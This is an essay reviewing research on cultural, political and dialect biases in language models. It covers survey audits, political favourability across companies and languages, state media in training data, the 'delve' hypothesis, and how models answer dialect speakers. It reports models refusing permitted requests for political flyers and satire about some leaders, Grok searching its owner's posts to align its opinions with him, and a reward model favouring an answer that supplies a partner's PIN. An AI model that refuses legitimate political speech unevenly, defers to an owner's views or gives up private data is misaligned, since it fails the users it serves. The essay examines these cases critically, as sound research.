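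More troublingly, some matches may reflect no opinions at all. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from an American census survey to 43 models, including GPT-4. Many models favoured whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers shuffled the answers to cancel this out, most models' responses were spread almost evenly across the options, as if chosen at random. These models therefore appeared to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly spread.

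If poorer and less-educated Americans give more varied answers to these polls, a reward model that barely distinguishes between the options would match their answers best. Researchers could check this by comparing Elle's ranking with that of a model that answers at random. Until someone makes this comparison, the ranking is weak evidence that reward models favour the views of less-educated Southerners.

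### Forced choices, wording and refusals

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, and a model that has to pick a letter may give an opinion it would never otherwise express. Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that the multiple-choice format can considerably change models' answers. Surveys also make people choose, but people hold their opinions outside the survey. Wightman and colleagues reduced the effect of forced choice by letting models reply freely and then extracting an answer. Open-ended political audits test a model's ordinary behaviour more directly.

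How a model generates its answers can matter more than the differences between countries. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked four small models questions from the World Values Survey and measured the average squared gap between their answers and a country's. Americans and Britons were 0.009 apart, and Germans and Iranians were 0.069 apart. One Mistral model explained its reasoning before each answer. When Libovický sampled its replies with some randomness, as chatbots normally do, its answers were 0.022 from the Americans', about as close as some Western countries are to each other. When he made it always choose the most likely next word, the gap was 0.188, nearly three times the gap between Germany and Iran.

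A model can also match a country question by question while giving combinations of answers that few people there would give. Among people, an opinion on one subject often predicts opinions on others. In the Mistral setup that matched Americans best on average, the correlations between answers differed more from the American ones than those of any two human populations in the study differed from each other.

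The wording of a question also affects models' answers. Nguyen and Ahmad asked the same questions in a neutral, friendly or combative tone, and one model's answers shifted by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 how justifiable homosexuality is, 25 of 29 rewordings changed its original answer. Many of these changes were probably small, since the answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale. In 42% of the model-question pairs that they could measure, the noise from wording and random sampling was larger than the typical difference between models.

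That result undermines claims that one model is more Western than another. It is weaker evidence against the finding that models in general lean Western, because the researchers compared the noise with differences between models, not with the gap between the models and the rest of the world. On average, the friendly and combative tones also pushed the models further towards self-expression and secular values.

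Khan and colleagues had reached a more negative conclusion in 2025, after testing five leading models. They found that cultural scores were unstable, that a match on some questions did not reliably predict a match on others, and that prompts could not reliably make a model represent a chosen culture. Wightman and colleagues' results give some reason to be less pessimistic about broad patterns. When they allowed for the variation in models' repeated answers, the scores changed considerably, but the main differences between groups remained. However, they did not test different wordings.

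Refusals are harder to handle. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, one Llama model never answered the questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, refused the question about national pride. These questions are among the best at distinguishing cultures. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 21% of the time, and the researchers dropped eight questions that at least one model wouldn't answer. Most of the eight concerned controversial topics or particular institutions, so the published gaps may leave out some of the sharpest disagreements.

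Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can make the answers less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad at first changed "How important is God" to ask about the role of God, because AceGPT had refused to answer the original. The new version was the least reliable of the ten questions, and restoring the original wording cut its typical noise by about a third. It is safer to report refusals separately, as Santurkar and colleagues did, since people sometimes decline to answer polls too.

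### Small leanings that change with the task

Researchers have also compared models with raters, including those in the POPQUORN dataset. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, asked 23 open models to judge how offensive, polite or intimate various texts were. On average, the models best matched White and college-educated raters. The tuned models scored 0.047 higher with White raters than with Black raters, which is about a fifth of a step on the five-point scale. The gap was larger for base models, at 0.089, so tuning didn't create it and may have reduced it. The models matched men and women about equally well.

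Occhipinti and colleagues checked whether the result came only from differences in how varied the groups' answers were. They compared the models' most likely answers with each group's most common one, and they repeated the analysis with equal numbers of raters. The order of the groups stayed the same for the tuned models and most of the base models, although the gaps shrank. The objection raised by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore can't fully explain the result, at least for this task.

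Other work suggests that these leanings depend on the dataset. According to a published summary, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* covers about 75,000 judgements by three models. The probability that a model agreed with a rater was between 0.46 and 0.55 for every demographic group. The models agreed more often with White and college-educated raters on POPQUORN's emails, with men on Wikipedia comments, and with minority raters on Santy and colleagues' hate-speech texts. Disagreement among raters about a text predicted the models' agreement with them far better than the raters' backgrounds did.

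These findings conflict less than they seem to, since both studies found a small lean towards White and college-educated raters on the same emails. The second shows that this lean may not hold for other texts and that switching models seldom removes it.

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) report that four small models' judgments of harmful content were consistently least like those of young men from sub-Saharan Africa. They suspect a bias in the pretraining text. But when they profiled the models on the texts that these raters had judged, the pattern held for only two of the four. It was consistent only on other datasets.

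Telling a model to answer as a member of a group can make its answers match that group less well. Occhipinti and colleagues found that tuned models matched Black raters less well when told to answer as a Black person, especially on offensiveness. Black raters did find the comments more offensive than average, but the models overstated the difference by about half. The models also raised their offensiveness ratings when told to answer as a woman, although women's ratings were very close to average. The prompt seems to have triggered a stereotype. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2025) also found notable effects of gender, race and age in such prompts, contrary to some earlier studies.

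### Why a match does not identify a cause

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's tuned models resembled the company's reported raters, who were mostly young and had degrees. They warned that the resemblance didn't show where the models' opinions came from, because the data and raters behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public.

OpenAI's survey of 19 InstructGPT raters didn't record politics, income or religion, so nobody can check most of the supposed resemblance. Most of the respondents weren't American, and a graduate in Dhaka may have little in common politically with a graduate in Boston. Older people's opinions already matched the base models' answers poorly, before any rater had compared an answer. This weakens Santurkar and colleagues' suggestion that the match was poor because hardly any of the raters were over 65.

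A developer's rule can make a model's answers match a group's survey answers without any contribution from that group. For example, if a developer in California writes that a model should support equal rights for gay people, the model will agree with Swedes more often than with Bulgarians, even if no Swede wrote its rules, rated its answers or contributed to its pretraining text.

Pretraining text is an equally uncertain explanation. Tao and colleagues attribute the Western lean to it, but Nguyen and Ahmad object that models trained on a lot of Chinese text lean the same way. They also cite AceGPT, which is weaker evidence because it could not be placed on the map after its refusals. Nguyen and Ahmad asked all their questions in English, so the Chinese models might have answered differently in Chinese.

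People can also influence a model without making its answers resemble their own. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on the American public's rules matched American opinion polls slightly less closely than the model trained on Anthropic's rules.

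## Audits of models from different companies and countries

Auditors give many models the same requests and compare the answers, usually without access to the companies' training data or internal rules. In one of the largest political audits, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically important people. They measured how favourable each description was and asked no opinion questions. The work first appeared as a preprint in 2024, and the published answers date from November and December of that year, so they come from an older generation of models.

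### Describing 3,991 political figures

The list included politicians, soldiers, activists, judges and writers, all born after 1850 and alive in 1920 or later. The models came from the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The researchers worked in the six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish), but used each model only in the languages it officially supported.

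To score a model, the researchers first gave it an ordinary request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then opened a new conversation, showed the same model its own description as the work of "someone", and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose one of five options from "very negative" to "very positive", which the researchers converted into evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. Claude rated its own description of Snowden as neutral.

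The researchers had GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and assign whichever of 61 political labels fitted, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it. For each language, they averaged the scores of everyone with a given label, then subtracted the label's average across all languages and that language's general tendency to be positive. If supporters of human rights average 0.60 across all languages and 0.66 in Spanish, but Spanish answers are 0.04 more positive about everybody, the Spanish score for human rights is +0.02. A negative score means only that the descriptions were less favourable than usual.

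Each model judged its own writing, so a low score could come from a harsh description or from a mild description that the model judged harshly. The researchers acknowledge that the labels may also reflect a Western view of who counts as corrupt or peaceful.

### Differences by language, region and company

The main dimension of difference, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation, ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in English, French and Spanish fell towards the progressive end, and those in Chinese, Russian and Arabic towards the nationalist end. In Chinese, models were relatively favourable to China's supporters and harsh on its critics. In Russian they were more critical of the West, and in Arabic they were relatively favourable to free-market advocates.

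Comparing models by region of origin showed a similar pattern. Western models described people who championed human rights, equality and minority groups relatively favourably. Russian models described anti-imperialists and supporters of nationalisation more favourably, and Chinese models gave especially critical descriptions of China's opponents. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest and described advocates of human rights, peace and equality less favourably. However, that group contained only two models, both much smaller than GPT-4o.

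Region and language are hard to separate in these averages. The Russian models answered only in Russian and English, while Claude answered in all six languages, so part of the gap between Russian and Western models could be due to language. The October 2024 version of the study, which used older models, has a cleaner comparison. Buyl and colleagues compared Western and non-Western models in English only, and the Western models were still more favourable to advocates of human rights and equality, though the non-Western models came from just three companies.

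Models from companies in the same country also differed. Buyl and colleagues found that, when answering in English, Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures, while xAI's Grok favoured those who stood for national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok on this measure, and Meta's resembled Gemini, so the politics of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, may not explain Grok's position. Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen more strongly favoured figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan more strongly favoured those associated with central planning. The researchers suggest that Baidu was aiming at the domestic market and Alibaba at an international one.

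Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said in an interview that these differences "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could matter because so many people use the models (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

### Four causes of the same answer

Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify what causes the differences between models, although the study's title attributes them to the models' creators. If a Chinese model describes a Hong Kong activist harshly, its developers may dislike the activist, the company may have a policy of avoiding trouble with customers or officials, or Chinese law may forbid a kinder answer. The model may instead have learned from harsh Chinese text, in which case an American model could give the same answer in Chinese.

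An audit can narrow these possibilities by holding some of them constant.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What can still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in two countries | Only the request | All four causes |
| Two companies in one country, one language | National law and most of the available text | Staff beliefs, company policy, choice of data |
| Two models from one company | National law and most of the staff | Training methods, data, rules for each product |
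| One model in two languages | Staff, national law and usually policy | Training text, translation, uneven safety training |
| One model with different text added | Everything except the text | The text |

Buyl and colleagues' most striking list comes from a comparison that belongs in the top row and also changes the language. American models answering in English were much more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Any of the four causes could have produced these differences.

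### The same model in two languages

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on training text in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for passages from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this material.

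The researchers then further pretrained Llama 2 13B, an American model trained on little Chinese text, on various Chinese documents. After it was trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and general Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

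Commercial models showed the pattern expected from this experiment. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, and research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time. The newer GPT-4o gave the more favourable answer in Chinese 84% of the time, according to an AI judge. OpenAI's staff and the laws it operates under were the same for both languages, so they are unlikely to explain the difference.

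A wider test covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Models tended to be more favourable to a government in its country's language than in English when that country's press was less free. This is only a correlation, and less free countries differ from freer ones in many other ways. Still, together with the Llama experiment, it makes a good case that censorship can influence a foreign company's model even if no law binds the company. According to Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, the researchers found no evidence that governments had done this on purpose.

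Language also matters on subjects unrelated to any one government. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics, such as immigration and climate change, in 16 languages. Each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral for each topic and language. The researchers then measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its passages for and against.

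Only 12% of the variation in this neutral point was systematic. The other 88% came from differences among passages on the same topic in the same language, mostly because the prompts were worded differently. The language of the prompt explained 62% of the systematic variation, or about 7% of the total, and the choice of model explained 12%, or about 1% of the total. Most of the remaining systematic variation came from the topic. No language leaned one way on every topic. The pattern was similar across companies, and the average of ten models predicted the eleventh fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61.

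These figures probably understate the difference a company can make. None of the 11 models came from Russia or the Arab world, where Buyl and colleagues found some of the most distinctive models. The method would also miss a model that shifted its supporting, opposing and neutral passages in the same direction. Because every model received the same translations, some of the language effect could come from the translators' choice of words.

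### National law and a model's country of origin

Direct censorship is easiest to suspect in Chinese models. *Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions* (2026) summarizes a study in which Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 sensitive political questions to four Chinese and five Western models. The Chinese models refused to answer or distorted their answers far more often. Law is a plausible reason, but the two groups also differed in staff, policy and training text.

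*Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) audited four leading models' attitudes to world leaders and found that DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly, so home-country favouritism doesn't fully explain its ratings.

The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) that American companies now widely use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. People therefore often use models developed in another country. Running such a model on an American server avoids any filter in the developer's own app, but it does not change what the model learned in training.

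In smaller countries, the only well-known models are often foreign. In *Researchers* (University of Copenhagen, 2026), an audit of voting advice in Denmark, chatbots disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance. Some never suggested the Conservatives or two other parties as a first choice. The three favoured parties are on the left, in the centre and on the economically liberal right, so a simple left-wing bias doesn't explain the result. The researchers note that most of the chatbots learned mainly from English-language, typically American, sources.

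### Refusing to criticise authoritarian leaders

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found that models broadly criticised Western leaders more readily than the West's rivals, the opposite of what would be expected if they simply echoed Western interests. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, asked ten models in English for protest flyers and satirical limericks about governments and leaders. Half of the targets were in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The rest were in Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, which have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

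The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The table shows eight of the ten.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
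| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It wrote none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand, and sometimes wrote that it had a rule against targeting any political leader. The Board rightly warns that a model's stated reasons are unreliable.

This is good evidence that models don't simply serve Western governments. But the Board's categories don't separate the West from its rivals, since Turkey and Thailand are both American allies. When models gave opinions, they also tended to favour freer governments. Llama 4 Maverick said users should support the leaders and governments of the United States, Britain, Chile and Taiwan, and never recommended supporting those of the restrictive places. A model can therefore judge the Chinese Communist Party by liberal democratic standards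 and still refuse to help someone protest against the party's leader.

Across the board, the models were also less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against restrictive governments, often because of the danger or legal risk. A cautious safety policy could explain both this and many of the refusals, since a flyer mocking the Thai king could get someone arrested. Such caution would be rather Western, and in practice it would protect the king from mockery.

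Foreign law alone does not explain the refusals well. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, which has robust protections for free speech, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against President Erdoğan, even though Turkey punishes criticism. A company's home country or general culture also cannot easily explain why Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests about restrictive places while Gemini 3 Flash, also from Google, refused none.

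The Board's breakdown lists Gemini 3 Flash as refusing 25% of requests to criticise Taiwan's leaders, although the report also says this model refused none. Six models' figures seem to be attached to the wrong names. Matching them to the overall rates suggests that the 25% belongs to DeepSeek-V3, which refused only about 3% for the other permissive places. This would be surprising if the Chinese model had simply learned to favour Beijing, but it may have learned to avoid the whole subject.

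Each percentage in the table is based on 40 different requests, repeated up to five times. The Board tested the models without the extra filters that companies can add, so its results may not match what people see in an app. Meta funds the Board and makes Llama, but Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that Meta had no role in the research.

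### Grok and Elon Musk's posts

In July 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 4, Zeff (2025), in *Grok 4 seems to consult Elon Musk to answer controversial questions*, reported that the model seemed to consult X posts by Musk, xAI's leader, when answering questions about Israel and Palestine, abortion or immigration law. Grok displayed its searches as it worked, so users could see it searching for posts from Musk's account. Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher who documented the behaviour, thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended it.

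xAI's explanation was similar. When someone asked "What do you think?", the company said, Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was a product of xAI. It then looked for what xAI or Musk had said, in order "to align itself with the company". xAI first added a note to the system prompt saying that this was not the policy it wanted and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. It then told Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

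If xAI's account is right, Musk's opinions reached users even though nobody wrote a rule to promote them. An ordinary audit would have missed this. If Grok had picked up the same opinions in training, an auditor would have found only that its answers resembled Musk's, and could have attributed the resemblance to company policy, like-minded staff or the posts on X in its training text.

The influence of ordinary employees' beliefs is even harder to isolate, because employees write the policies and choose the data. Anthropic's experiment with rules written by the public comes closest to separating policy from belief, since the rules changed while the developers stayed the same. In the reverse experiment, two teams with different politics would train models using the same rules and data, to test whether the models differed.

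## Dialect and writing style in model output

An audit of a model's opinions misses much of what people notice about a chatbot, such as the words it uses often or its tendency to answer everyone in American English. Researchers can measure a model's voice by counting words, looking for the grammar of particular dialects, asking readers how formal or condescending an answer sounds, and recording which foods, festivals and celebrities the model mentions by default.

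### The "delve" hypothesis

In early 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT used "delve" far more than most writers do. AOL's *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, a column from April of that year, reported that the word appeared in half a percent of articles on PubMed, a database of medical research, which was 10 to 100 times the share of a few years earlier. According to the columnist, AI companies hire raters in African countries, and these raters passed on their own vocabulary, including "delve", which is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. The column gave no figures for Nigerian usage, and the only worker it named was a content moderator in Kenya. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) describes another version, in which the word came from Nigerian text on the web rather than from raters.

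Nigerians may well use "delve" more than other English speakers do, but the evidence is thin. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including four forms of "delve", that had spread through medical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT overused. They then searched for these words in collections of text from different English-speaking countries and found no variety in which they were especially common. But most of the collections contained only about a million words, and a collection of mostly news text they also checked had only about four uses of "delve", in all its forms, per million words. The search could therefore easily have missed a real difference.

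In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) counted pairs of neighbouring words. "Delve" appeared in five of about 400,000 pairs in Nigerian writing and 22 of 7 million in American writing, so the Nigerian rate was about four times as high. But one use of a word normally creates two pairs, so the five Nigerian pairs could come from as few as three uses. The two collections also contain different kinds of writing.

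It is also unclear how many Nigerians rated ChatGPT's answers. Only one respondent to the InstructGPT survey was African (from Zimbabwe), but that survey concerned an earlier model.

### Do raters prefer the overused words?

Tuning seems to change a model's vocabulary. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared how a base Llama model and its tuned version continued the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts. The tuned model used "underscore" as a verb about 125 times per million words, compared with about four for the base model. But tuning uses sample answers as well as preferences, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

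Juzek and Ward also tested preferences directly, first by asking 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. The participants showed no significant preference overall, but when the abstract with the overused words had "delve" in its first sentence, they chose the other one about 58% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already knew "delve" as a sign of AI writing.

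For their second experiment, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, 90% of them in Africa. Each person saw up to 20 pairs of abstracts that differed in how many words typical of the tuned model they contained. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, but their main test treated the 4,039 ratings as independent, although they came from about 200 people. A second analysis allowed for this but tested whether the figure differed from zero instead of from 50%. Its margin of error implies that chance alone would produce a gap from 50% at least this large about 13% of the time.

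Even if the preference is real, it looks too weak to explain the change in vocabulary. A preference of 52.4% is odds of 1.1 to 1. With the DPO setting used for OLMo (a beta of 0.1), preference tuning would raise those odds to the tenth power, or about 2.6 to 1, whereas the tuned Llama model used "underscore" 29 times as often as the base model. The comparison is rough, and real raters may have had stronger preferences. Juzek and Ward suggest that rushed raters might treat impressive words as a sign of quality. If so, their experiment may have missed the effect, because they excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and those could be the people who skim.

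Neither experiment tests the proposed African influence. The second excluded every abstract containing "delve" to avoid the effect of the word's bad reputation. It also had no American or British participants, so it can't show whether Africans like these words more than other people do.

### Before and after Nigerian raters lost access

Chooi's study comes closest to testing the influence of Nigerian raters. In March 2024, Remotasks, a rating platform owned by Scale AI, cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan. Meta had released Llama 2 in July 2023 and released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Chooi had both models answer standard sets of prompts and measured how far the word pairs in their answers were from those in Nigerian and American writing, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

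| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from American English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Tuning moved both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 away from both kinds of English, though Llama 2 moved less far from the Nigerian kind. Chooi nonetheless concludes that tuning moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it. The changes are tiny. The base models were closer to the Nigerian collection before any rater had seen an answer, which suggests that the collections differ in more than nationality.

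The most interesting difference was that the tuned Llama 2 tended to write "it is" where Llama 3.1 wrote "it's". Chooi cites research describing formal English in Nigeria as a mark of education. Nigerian raters could have rewarded that formality, but Meta could equally have decided between releases that its model should sound friendlier. Chooi also infers, from Meta's likely business with Scale AI, that the company used Nigerian raters. The tuned Llama 3.1 used "delve" slightly more often than the tuned Llama 2, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but the counts (12 and 7 word pairs) are too small to support a conclusion.

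The words that models use most often can also change quickly. In the abstracts that Juzek and Ward generated, "delves" fell from 183 uses per million words with ChatGPT-3.5 to 23 with GPT-4o mini, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Juzek and Ward don't know whether OpenAI intervened, raters grew tired of "delve" or something else changed.

OpenAI could test the hypothesis that "delve" came from African raters by checking its records. They would need to show whether sample answers by Nigerian writers contained the word more often than other people's, and whether Nigerian raters chose answers containing it more often than American raters who saw the same options. For now, human feedback is a plausible cause of overused words in general, but the claim about "delve" is a guess.

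In 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote that "delve" in a cold email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. The Nigerian news site TheCable reported that Nigerians objected. Chooi worries that AI detectors could also mistake human writing for AI output, on a larger scale, and cites earlier evidence that the detectors are biased against non-native English speakers.

### How ChatGPT answered speakers of other dialects

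Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, studied how ChatGPT responds to users who write in nonstandard English. They took about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English from letters, text messages and social media, and had GPT-3.5 reply. Two of the researchers then checked the messages and replies for ten distinctive features of each variety, such as the missing article in the Kenyan phrase "All I wish you is happy stay".

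| Variety | Share kept | Features in replies, compared with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% | 230 against 295 |
| Standard British | 72% | 210 against 291 |
| Indian | 16% | 12 against 73 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 5.5 against 44 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 9 against 90 |
| Irish | 4% | 1 against 26 |
| African American, Scottish, Singaporean and Jamaican | 2–3% | 1–2 against 37–63 each |

The high British figure overstates how much GPT-3.5 adapted to British writers. Eight of the nine British features it kept are also grammatical in American English, so it would have produced many of them anyway. Spelling is a better test of adaptation. About 45% of the British messages used distinctively British spelling, but only about 5% of the replies did. GPT-3.5 also never added a listed feature of Nigerian or Kenyan English that the writer had not used, so any influence African raters had on ChatGPT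 does not appear in these grammatical features.

Native speakers then rated replies on five-point scales. On average, they rated GPT-3.5's replies to the other eight varieties as 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than its replies to standard American and British English. They also rated these replies 9% worse at understanding the message. However, they rated replies to African American English as no more stereotyping than replies to the standard varieties.

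Some of these gaps may come from the study's design. Speakers rated only replies to their own variety, so a group that tends to give high scores would make replies look both more demeaning and more respectful. Speakers of the eight varieties did rate the replies as 10% more respectful, which fits this explanation, but their lower scores for understanding do not. The messages also differed, since the standard ones came from Reddit and the Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian ones came from personal letters. Both models are now several generations old, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to current chatbots.

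### Reward models and African American English

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of different messages by using the same content in two dialects. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American English. They then checked whether 17 open reward models still gave the better answer the higher score.

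Accuracy fell for every model, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a reward model preferred a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but preferred an answer that supplied a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" A chatbot tuned with such a model could learn to behave less safely with people who write this way.

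All 17 reward models also scored the answers rewritten in African American English lower than the originals, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. They scored answers in mainstream English higher even when the prompt was in African American English. The rewriting software may explain much of this apparent prejudice against the dialect. It changed spelling to imitate pronunciation, turning "upload" into "uploat" in one answer, and students who spoke the dialect had earlier rated such text only 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

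The results were different for 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. Nine reward models gave significantly higher scores to African American English, six to mainstream English, and two showed no significant preference. This test is also imperfect, because the texts were mostly tweets and were scored without a prompt, but its results make a general bias against the dialect hard to establish. The drop in accuracy is more worrying, although it too depends on the rewritten text.

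Mire and colleagues think that a shortage of African American English in the preference data partly explains the drop. This is plausible because preference tuning created gaps between other English dialects in earlier experiments. But more diverse raters alone would not make up the shortage.

### Whether people want a model to use their dialect

Having a model answer everyone in standard English is defensible. Many people learn to read and write a standard form at school, and someone in Kingston may want an answer about a tax form in the same English as the form. Users may also prefer a formal style, as the Nigerian attitudes that Chooi describes suggest. But people who write differently may feel they have to change how they write to get good answers. Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which speakers of African American English described frustration at doing this.

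When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to match the style of each message, native speakers rated its replies as 9% more stereotyping and 6% worse at understanding the message. GPT-4's imitations showed better understanding and seemed warmer, but speakers rated them as 18% more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's. Stereotyping increased for all varieties, but most for standard American and British English, which was the main reason the gap between varieties shrank.

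Speakers disagreed about the results. One Nigerian was glad that ChatGPT was "responding like people like me", while another felt "like I was being stereotyped a bit". A Jamaican was impressed by how much patois ChatGPT understood. A speaker of African American English was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot reproducing the dialect.

Two other studies found different reactions to models' use of African American English. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), university students who spoke the dialect preferred chatbots that used standard English, and they rated the chatbot with the heaviest dialect worst, especially for offensiveness. The researchers attribute its low ratings to exaggerated phonetic changes and add that the students may be accustomed to technology in standard English. By contrast, the Black Americans in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) generally did not find models' attempts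 at the dialect offensive or mocking, although they often thought the models' text sounded more like African American English than transcripts of real speech did. The researchers recommend letting Black Americans turn the dialect on when they want it.

The evidence so far seems to suggest that understanding a dialect and writing in it are separate abilities, and that only writing in it risks insulting the user. A developer can make a model understand every dialect as well as possible and let users choose the style of its answers.

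### Indian and American writers with AI suggestions

A model's writing style can also change how people write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, about half saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key.

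| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |
| Share of finished text from suggestions | 53% | 42% |

Agarwal and colleagues state in their summary that Americans gained more efficiency, but the time saved did not differ significantly between the groups. They base this claim on writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. Indians accepted more suggestions, so each one contributed less. Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to edit suggestions in more of their pieces (63.5% against 59.4%), but their test counted 100 resamplings of the same pieces as new evidence, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

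The change in style is better supported. On a similarity scale from −1 to 1, Indian and American pieces on the same topic averaged 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Suggestions moved Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to that of unaided Americans, and Americans' writing 0.12 standard deviations closer to that of unaided Indians. Writing also became more uniform within both groups, so part of the apparent Americanisation is both groups moving towards GPT-4o's style.

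The emails show that the change went beyond subject matter. They mention few cultural details, but writers still have to decide how formally and directly to ask a boss for time off. A simple program could tell Indian from American emails 83% of the time when people wrote unaided, but only 60% of the time when they had suggestions. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for about 55% of the emails written with suggestions.

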